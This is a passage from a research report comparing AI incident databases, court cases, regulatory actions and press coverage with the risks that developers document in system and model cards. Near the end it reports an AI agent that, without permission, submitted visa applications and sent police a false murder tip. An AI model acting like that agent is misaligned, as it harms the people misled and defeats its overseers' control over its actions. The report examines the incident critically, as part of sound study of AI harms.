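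Readers can put more trust in the labels for the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Claude models assign incidents to the same 24 subdomains, and the models' agreement was about 0.9 on the same scale. The larger model also agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Models from the same company may make some of the same mistakes, but the agreement with a human coder makes this less of a worry.

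### How many incidents there are, and of what kind

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited by Globaia. The pace has continued to increase. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, based on the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025). Atherton, an editor at the database, counted 108 more from November 2025 to January 2026. The database added 148 from May to July 2026, and its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November. The OECD monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, up from 14,530 in the spring, when more than a third were hazards.

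Deliberate misuse by people is now the largest category, at 43% of the 9,001 incidents in the merged collection, while failures and limitations of AI systems account for 13%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that the share caused by unreliable or incapable systems fell. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harms from people's interactions with chatbots, such as delusions, rose.

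*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown, sorting the 148 entries from May to July into ten themes. The table's last column lists the systems that typically appear in the incident titles.

| Theme | New entries | Systems typically involved |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Voice, video and image generators, usually unidentified |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 | Video and image generators, a few chatbots |
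| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official records | 19 | Chatbots and legal research tools |
| Physical safety | 18 | Robotaxis, delivery robots, driver assistance |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | Image generators |
| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 | Image and voice generators |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 | Mostly ChatGPT |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | AI agents, AI-assisted hacking tools |
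| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 | Facial recognition, automated moderation |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Pricing and hiring software |

Atherton warns against reading such counts as frequencies. Fourteen of the 25 political entries, for example, concern Kosovo, where reports of manipulated media around an election prompted Atherton to search local coverage, working backwards in time. Without that search, the category would have been less than half as large, even though the amount of fake political video would have been the same.

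### Which incidents involve frontier models

Frontier labs mostly don't make the systems involved in three of the ten themes: physical safety, public-sector power, and jobs and prices. These themes account for 31 entries, or 21%. At least six of those entries involve robotaxis from Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google DeepMind. Robotaxis are very different products from chatbots, and readers wouldn't expect a chatbot's system card to cover how well a car detects cyclists.

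Some harms also involve a company with a frontier lab but have little to do with its frontier models. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents at Google from November 2024. In one, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Tests of Gemini could have been expected to catch only the first incident.

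Another 41 entries, or 28%, concern chatbots, agents and errors in formal records. Many of these involve general-purpose language models. ChatGPT or its underlying model, GPT-4o, appears in the titles of at least eight of the 11 entries on self-harm, delusion and violence.

The remaining 76 entries, just over half, mostly involve fake video, audio or images. This fits the MIT tracker's finding that generators of such content account for about half of reported incidents. According to Booth, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined.

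The fake-media cases are the hardest to trace to a developer. Some frontier labs make image and video generators, but so do many other companies, and a scam victim rarely learns whose generator the scammer used. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. The merged collection lists no company as the AI's supplier or deployer for 1,706 of its 3,828 misuse incidents. As of mid-November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents*, a specialist website that tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, also listed no model for 170 of its 289 cases.

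Excluding the unidentified cases greatly changes the mix of harms. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Misuse made up only 8% of these, compared with 43% of all incidents, while failures of AI systems made up 30%, compared with 13%. A lab that studied only incidents traceable to a particular company would conclude that system failures were a bigger problem than misuse.

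### Why some harms never become entries

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and leave a record. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. Suppose one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another has a 50% chance. Because the chances multiply, about 26% of the first kind would enter the database, but less than 2% of the second. If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear about 17 times as often.

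Incident databases easily capture a fatal robotaxi crash because it happens at a known time and place, the vehicle is visibly automated, a regulator investigates, and reporters want to cover it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the problem.

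People also can't report an AI system they don't know about. One of the summer's entries concerns an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants. A candidate who never hears of such a score knows only that they were rejected. With scams, people can make the opposite mistake and report AI where none was used. Many titles include the phrase "purportedly AI-generated", and some of those voices and pictures may have come from a human impersonator or ordinary editing software.

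Language also affects which harms get recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on all three collections and found that they rely mostly on English-language sources. The OECD monitor's search page has four language filters, for Arabic, English, French and German. The cluster of Kosovo entries suggests how much local reporting an editor can find by looking, but most countries haven't had that attention.

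Incident databases are especially likely to miss harms that develop slowly. A child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any single event that someone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues that incident records probably undercount such dependence, along with subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems. The paper's own cases all came from third parties such as journalists, litigants and regulators, and none included a child's own account.

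Incident databases also tend to miss job losses. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates individual incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many events, including job losses. An older version of the tracker recorded no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. A company that stops hiring junior staff produces no single event to report. The employment incidents that do appear usually involve a particular decision that someone can dispute, such as Meta's AI-assisted layoffs, which allegedly fell disproportionately on staff on protected leave.

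News coverage of death is similarly skewed. Our World in Data, a research website, compared the causes of US deaths in 2023 with coverage in three large news outlets. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths from the causes it considered, but only 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received far more coverage than their share of deaths. This has little effect on public health statistics, because officials count deaths from death certificates. Researchers who study AI harms have no equivalent record and often have to use the news.

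### Evidence from outside the press

OpenAI published one of the few figures on the scale of private harm. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by December 2025, so 0.15% would be almost 1.3 million people a week. The same researchers searched the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025, six of them about individual people.

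The two figures measure different things. Many of those 1.3 million people were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice. But they are the people a bad answer could hurt most, and almost all of their conversations stay private. A death may lead to a lawsuit and a news story, but if a chatbot talks someone out of calling a doctor and the person survives, probably nobody outside the company will hear of it.

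Companies could fill part of this gap, but they rarely disclose AI harms in their published reports. A study of 9,821 annual reports from UK companies found only seven that disclosed harm from AI. In the US, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents matched to their SEC filings. The filings did mention the general type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Annual reports and SEC filings are written for investors, so a low figure doesn't prove that a company is hiding something. But the SEC filings cover diffuse harms least, and the press also tends to miss these.

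Liability is one reason companies withhold reports of their own incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain a detailed internal account of what went wrong. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would share their own cases, and concedes that after eight years this has not happened as intended. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, so some of the missing information exists but is not public.

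Other harms are too common for a list of incidents to be of much use. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. At that rate, Grok would have produced more images in less than 20 minutes than the AI Incident Database has entries. For harms on this scale, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms.

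### What a rising count can mean

The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely each harm is to become an entry. If use triples, the rate of harm halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case, the number of entries will triple even though each use has become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and suicide. They estimated that US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate how often the chatbot responded badly, they used OpenAI's published results for successive models. These implied that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. On these figures, conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million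 in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the rate fell from 60% to about a third.

The estimates suggest that more suicidal users were receiving bad responses, but that any one conversation was less likely to produce one. Over the same period, individual cases in the AI Incident Database tripled from two to six, so someone who saw only the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous for these users.

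These numbers are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may respond quite differently. OpenAI's results also came from conversations it described as challenging, so the totals for bad responses may be too high. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling, and about a 10% probability that harm per use was rising. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

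Media attention is harder to measure, and it can raise or lower the number of incidents recorded. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Atherton told TIME that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise in the AI Incident Database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, agrees that attention inflates the count, but argues that journalists also lose interest in incidents as they become routine. A tenth voice-cloning scam in the same city, for example, may not make the local paper. The paper suggests that this loss of interest probably has a much larger effect, which would mean that the gap between recorded and actual incidents is growing.

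Crime is the hardest case, because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and their failures usually go unreported. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists five AI-assisted attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Some of that growth is probably real, but security companies have also been looking harder. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend. For voice-cloning fraud, they reached a result only by using a weak stand-in for the number of people scammers targeted. So for much of the largest category in the databases, nobody can yet say whether the harm is growing faster than AI use.

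## Which harms reach the courts, the regulators and the press?

Lawsuits and official investigations cover a different mix of AI harms from the incident databases. Claims by authors, artists and other copyright owners make up most AI litigation, yet none of the ten themes in the AI Incident Database's summer entries concerns copyright. Fraud is common in the databases, but its victims can seldom identify anyone to sue.

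### What people sue over

The consulting firm J.S. Held's tracker of AI disputes covered 468 cases by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). Plaintiffs had filed 115 of them that year, up from about 85 in all of 2025. The firm's July release, *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), reported that copyright and content-creator claims were the majority. It also described two newer kinds of case: product liability claims over what chatbots tell people, and class actions over the use of people's voices to train voice models.

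*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) gives more detailed counts for US federal courts. Yu and Hutson searched a government archive for opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. After they removed those in which AI was incidental, 559 opinions remained, dating from 2006 to April 2026. A language model sorted most of them by topic, and its labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 50.

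| Topic | Opinions | Share | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% | A party files a document with AI-generated errors |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% | One company accuses another of copying its patented AI |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% | A business makes false claims about its AI |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% | An app stores users' facial geometry without consent |
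| Harmful conduct | 38 | 7% | Negligent use of AI leads to an injury or other loss |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 4% | A hiring tool allegedly disadvantages older applicants |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3% | A large platform allegedly uses AI to shut out rivals |

Some of these labels are misleading. Only 29 of the 135 intellectual property opinions involve people suing the owner of an AI system that allegedly used their work. In 57, one AI owner sued another. Many of the consumer protection cases concern AI that did less than the seller promised, such as software that would supposedly pick profitable products to sell online.

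The table also understates injuries from chatbots, because those suits are recent and many of the important ones are in state courts. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) had counted 90 US copyright suits against AI companies by March 2026. In November 2025, it listed 13 product liability suits over injuries and six defamation suits. Plaintiffs had filed seven of the 13 product liability suits on a single day.

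The injury list is now out of date. In September 2026, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 suits against OpenAI, according to a Guardian report that their law firm, Edelson (2026), quotes. They allege that ChatGPT induced the attacker to kill. J.S. Held added only 42 cases that quarter, so it presumably either grouped these suits or left some out. Totals from different trackers are therefore hard to compare.

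### What a lawsuit needs

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which roughly means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The plaintiff then has to prove the injury and its cause, and winning is of little use if the defendant can't pay.

Victims of fraud usually can't identify anyone to sue. The Colorado woman in the fake kidnapping had a clear loss but could not name anyone in a complaint. Yu and Hutson describe a case about robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, in which the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire could name the people allegedly responsible. It could also use a telephone consumer law that Congress had passed long before voice cloning.

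Yu and Hutson looked for disputes about AI displacing workers and did not find a significant number. A graduate can't easily sue over a job that a company never advertised. Class actions help when many people have small, similar claims, but they still need a law that covers the harm. Of the 37 class actions in the study, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes.

Sometimes the law that applies has little to do with the plaintiffs' main grievance. Job applicants are suing Eightfold AI under a law on credit reports, alleging that it scored them secretly. The AI Incident Database also lists this allegation. The law firm Jones Walker points out that, on the applicants' theory, even an unbiased hiring tool could create liability through how it collects and scores applicants' data. Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes in federal court depend more on which harms existing statutes recognise than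 on where AI has caused harm.

Causation is especially hard to prove in cases about suicide or violence. A company can blame the user's illness, other people, or the user's own decisions. The company also holds much of the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines this problem. J.S. Held lists the records that AI cases may require, including test results, system logs, model versions, prompts and outputs. Plaintiffs may therefore need a lab's unpublished safety tests to show that the lab knew about a danger.

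A false answer does not always count as a legal injury. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false statements ChatGPT produced about a public figure, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a University of Florida survey, the court held that readers could not reasonably take the output as fact, partly because OpenAI repeatedly warned users about errors. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent. A lab would still count the same answer as an error in its factual accuracy tests.

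Even a strong claim may not lead to payment. Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it took the company behind Character.AI to court this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October. Kahn mainly discusses a proposal to make AI companies liable for harm whether or not they were negligent. This would make injury cases easier to win, but plaintiffs would still have to show that the product caused the harm, and fraud victims would still have to find out whose product it was.

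### Why copyright does well in court

Copyright owners have fewer of these problems. A registered book has a known owner, copying often leaves evidence, and the large AI developers have money. US law also lets the owner of a registered work claim fixed damages, normally at least $750 per work, without proving lost sales.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its use of pirated books, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Jones Walker puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement did not decide whether training a model on books is legal. Its size is also a poor guide to how badly anyone was hurt, since the owners of a single pirated book could expect more than the $2,000 that the Colorado woman lost.

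Neither of the September system cards compared above has a section on copyright. OpenAI's older GPT-4o card is a partial exception, because it describes filters that stop the model from producing music. Labs have a reasonable explanation for the omission, since many copyright disputes are about how a company obtained its training data, which no test of the finished model can settle. Copyright owners are also better able to defend themselves than most people harmed by AI.

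But labs could test for part of the problem. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, for example, and a lab could measure how often its model reproduces protected lyrics on request. Publishing the result would give plaintiffs useful evidence, so a company has a reason to keep such tests private whether or not it thinks they concern safety. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so leaving these out of system cards reflects a narrower idea of harm than the OECD's.

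### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Governments can bring cases that individuals would struggle to bring. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want changes to the product as well as penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values.

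The suits rely on consumer protection law, so much of the argument is about what OpenAI told the public, and the states may not have to prove what caused any particular death. The states accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). System cards could therefore become important evidence. If a card reports a weakness, OpenAI can argue that it disclosed the problem, but the states can argue that the company knew about it and released the model anyway.

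OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that it will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some teen protections do not work as intended.

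Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Official concern about OpenAI extends beyond this group. Florida sued the company in June and British Columbia in September. New York's attorney general served a subpoena in June on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). Such suits can have large consequences. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures, ending claims by nearly every state over its social media platforms.

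The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating too. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, after Axios broke the story in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The agency is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena doesn't mean the FTC has found harm, and the agency has declined to say more. Until it brings a case or closes the inquiry, outsiders can't tell which harms it considers most serious.

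### Fabricated citations

Since 2023, judges have been finding filings that cite cases invented by chatbots, a kind of AI harm that reaches courts without a plaintiff having to sue over it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions about such filings. It normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented content.

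Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed about 712 cases in December 2025, with some 90% of the decisions written that year. The database had 1,398 cases in early May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. Some of this growth probably reflects better detection, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fakes.

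Case citations invented by AI are unusually easy to detect because a reader with access to legal records can check within minutes whether a case exists. The opposing side has a strong motive to check. The judge can then demand an explanation, impose a penalty and describe the error in a public decision. A patient who gets an invented drug dose from a chatbot has no opposing side to check it.

People representing themselves made these mistakes in 28 of the 50 newest cases in Charlotin's database as of early May, and lawyers made them in 18. Three cases involved judges, a prosecutor or an arbitrator, and one entry named nobody. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Only four of the 50 entries name a possible AI tool, so this harm is hard to trace to a developer although it is well documented. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's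 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that even leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Charlotin's list grew by about 150 cases a month between May and October. At that rate it would have gained about 450 in the three months when the AI Incident Database added 19 entries for errors in legal filings, journalism and official records combined. A specialist who follows court decisions can evidently find far more cases than a general database records. Charlotin's list still omits fakes that nobody notices. In an analysis of the lawyers in the list, a researcher writing for Stanford CIS also left out one known matter because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

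### What reporters find

Some press investigations uncover evidence that neither a court nor an outside tester would have. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, whose rules for the company's chatbots permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. An outside tester who posed as a child and received a romantic reply would probably have taken it for a failure of Meta's safeguards, when in fact Meta's own rules allowed it.

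Reporters can also investigate how the harm happened in cases that are already public. Charlotin's page links to *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), in which Koebler and Roscoe of 404 Media gathered lawyers' accounts of their mistakes. One lawyer in the database blamed viruses and malware on his computer. Such explanations are often self-serving, but they can show why a professional failed to check an answer, which a hallucination test does not measure.

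Individual investigations don't show how much coverage each harm receives, and the incident databases give only a rough idea. Deliberate misuse is their largest category, but they count an event once whether one outlet or a hundred covered it, and they leave out most reporting on copyright disputes and job losses.

News publishers also have a financial interest in one of these subjects, copyright. Nearly 400 local newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026, according to Copyhype (2026). The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) describes the launch of a tracker for publishers' lawsuits and licensing deals. This doesn't show that newspapers cover copyright unfairly.

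### How far the records agree

Yu and Hutson compared their federal opinions with the AI Incident Database and found substantial gaps in coverage, definitions and prevalence. The legal, regulatory and press records agree most closely on harms involving chatbots and vulnerable users. Families have sued over these harms, the eight states have made them central to their cases, and reporters have investigated them. But a lawsuit produces news stories, the stories become database entries, and attorneys general may then draw on the same cases. Because a single death can appear in every record, their agreement is weaker evidence of how common these harms are than it may seem.

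Regulators and the press have also become concerned about AI agents that act without permission, even when they do little damage. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US State Department visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete and never processed, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. A private plaintiff would have struggled to show an injury from either event. The White House nevertheless ordered frontier AI companies to disclose any known incidents of this kind. It was presumably worried about what a more capable agent might do, and labs give the same reason for many of their tests for severe risks.

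## How closely do the documented risks match the reported harms?

Developers' written warnings match the reported harms only loosely. The largest comparison so far covers models that anyone can download. Their developers mention bias and malfunction more often than these harms appear in reported incidents, and fraud and other misuse far less often. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for frontier labs' system cards, so the evidence about the labs is less direct.

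### Half a million model cards

Hugging Face is a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models, often with a model card. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. They compared the risks they found in the cards with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database and with the risks researchers had listed in MIT's AI Risk Repository.

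A keyword search for sections on risks, bias, limitations and similar subjects found 64,116 cards, but in 52,983 of them the developer had left the site's template text in place. After the team set aside those and the cards that only referred readers to another card, 9,668 remained, or about 2% of all the cards. These contained 37,401 mentions of a risk, many of them copies. Developers often adapt someone else's model, and Rao and colleagues suspect that they keep its risk section too. The team removed the repeats and catalogued the remaining 2,863 distinct risks.

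The language model GPT-4o extracted the mentions and sorted them into the seven risk domains, then did the same for the incidents. It agreed with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Rao and colleagues also tested it on the MIT repository, which people had already sorted, and it matched the human labels 83% of the time. Its most common error was labelling risks as misuse when people had placed them elsewhere, though the domains overlap and some of its choices were defensible.

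| Risk domain | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% | 1.6 |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% | 1.5 |
| 3. Misinformation | 10% | 13% | 0.8 |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% | under 0.5 |
| 2. Privacy and security | 3% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 5. Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 2% | 0.3 |
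| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% | 0.2 |

The ratio in the last column is a harm's share of the developers' warnings divided by its share of the recorded incidents. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Misuse has a ratio of about 0.2, so its share of the warnings is roughly a fifth of its share of the incidents.

The ratio compares proportions, so it doesn't show whether developers have written enough about any harm. Misuse accounts for 4% of the 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500, compared with about 190 misuse incidents. Because each column adds up to 100%, neglect of one harm makes the others look overemphasised. Removing misuse from both columns lowers the ratios for bias and malfunction to about 1.3 each. Bias and malfunction also account for just over half of the incidents, so developers have good reason to write about them.

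A ratio far from 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. In the MIT repository, 18% of the risks are socioeconomic or environmental, more than four times their share of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news, but they call misuse a blind spot for developers. This difference is reasonable, because a run of fraud cases shows that fraud is happening, whereas a lack of cases about lost jobs is little evidence that jobs aren't being lost.

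### Why developers seldom mention misuse

The kind of model that people share on Hugging Face partly explains this. Language models make up 62% of the collection, and only 17% of the risks in the catalogue involve output other than text. Many of the scams in the incident record depend on a fake voice or video, and the developer of a small translation model has little reason to warn about those.

Developers also tend to write about what they can measure. Their warnings include poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a bias "toward anime female characters". Misuse is harder to measure because it depends on how other people use the model, and developers who mention it are often vague. One model card for a video generator includes the warning that the model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to a romance scam, a fake political advert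 or a harmless use.

The mix of warnings changes quickly. Rao and colleagues also examined cards from October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Over the next two years, misuse's share of distinct risks quadrupled and privacy's grew sixfold, while misinformation's fell by about two thirds. Developers may have given misuse still more attention since then. But its share of incidents is about twice as large in the newer merged collection, so they would have had to write much more about it just to keep the ratio of warnings to incidents the same.

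Documentation is thin for image and video generators, which are more relevant to many of these incidents. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked the public documents for 14 widely used generators. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card, though their makers may still have safeguards.

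### What the seven domains hide

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence account for another 7%. Together they make up almost all of the misuse domain's 22%. Weapons and cyberattacks, which are in the same domain, can account for no more than about 1% of all incidents, or around ten cases. The table above combines all of these, which makes misuse look like one neglected subject.

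Frontier labs test for weapons and cyberattacks in more depth than for almost anything else. In a comparison by domain, a lab could publish 30 pages of those tests and appear to cover misuse thoroughly, even if it had never tested for the kinds of misuse that people mostly report. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close to this, with long chapters on both subjects and no section on fraud, though it does test for influence campaigns. (Cyberattacks would probably take up more of the incident record now, since reports of AI-assisted hacking have multiplied since January 2025, when the study's incidents end.)

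The system failures domain has the same problem. Models that are not capable or robust enough account for 35 of its 37 percentage points in the catalogue and for most of its incidents, including one in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The domain also includes AI systems that pursue goals of their own, which account for less than 1% of both the warnings and the incidents. Anthropic's alignment tests mainly address this second kind of problem, but a comparison by domain would also count them as covering failures like the warehouse accident.

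In privacy and security, leaks of personal information account for 7% of all incidents and attacks on AI systems for 1%. But both September system cards report tests for prompt injection, a type of attack, and neither has a section on personal data. The incident figures may understate the current danger from attacks, because AI agents that read web pages and act on them have become much more common.

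Allmendinger and colleagues measured how much the choice of categories can matter, using the risk warnings that companies file with the SEC. For each of their 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company had mentioned that kind of harm before the incident or in its next filing. They first matched warnings to incidents by the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, then by its seven domains, and finally counted a warning about any AI harm as a match.

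| What counts as a match | All incidents without a match | System failures without a match | Harms to society without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Here, "harms to society" means disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information people share, and concentration of power. When the researchers match by domain instead of subdomain, the share of these harms that companies' filings appear to cover rises to about two fifths. The increase comes from counting, for example, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to the news media, because both belong to the misinformation domain.

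Even the count of 24 subdomains is generous to the companies, because a general or passing mention of a risk could qualify. The team had two AI models reread the filings behind a sample of 94 matches. Each model judged that around 40 rested on a general sentence, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed." A passing mention in a system card, such as OpenAI's remark about fraud in the GPT-6 Astra card, could also count.

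### How far the findings apply to frontier labs

The Hugging Face cards are a poor guide to what Anthropic or OpenAI publishes. Where cards had a separate risk section, it averaged about 760 characters, or roughly 120 words. Most of the developers were probably individuals or small teams without staff to test for misuse. By contrast, *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine leading AI providers publish numerical safety results, and six of them compare those results with earlier versions of their models.

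A mention is also much weaker evidence than a test. A developer can write that a model may produce biased text without having checked, and that sentence counts the same as one based on months of work. It counts again each time someone copies the card. Rao and colleagues say they used all 37,401 mentions for the comparison, but they report the same main percentages for the 2,863 distinct risks, so it is hard to tell how much the copying affects the result.

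Frontier labs may have the opposite bias and overemphasize misuse. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, criticize AI companies' occasional risk disclosures for focusing almost entirely on malicious use and ignoring harm from ordinary commercial use. Such disclosures include Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on people caught abusing their models. So we can't assume that the low figure for misuse on Hugging Face also applies to the labs. The labs may still pay too little attention to fraud specifically, since their most detailed misuse tests cover other kinds of misuse.

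### What the labs publish research on

Strauss and colleagues looked for gaps in research papers instead of model cards. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They cut the collection roughly in half by searching for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk". They then used an OpenAI model to classify the remaining papers by title and abstract, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

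The model assigned each of these papers to one of eight categories. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Using two AI models, the team estimated that only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems that people already use. The share was similarly low for companies and universities.

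The team also searched the whole collection for subjects where deployed AI could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Many papers had authors at several institutions, so the team credited each institution only for its share of the authors. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers matched, or 4%, compared with 6% for the universities. The companies had about nine papers on medical settings, eight on misinformation, six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and two on copyright. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

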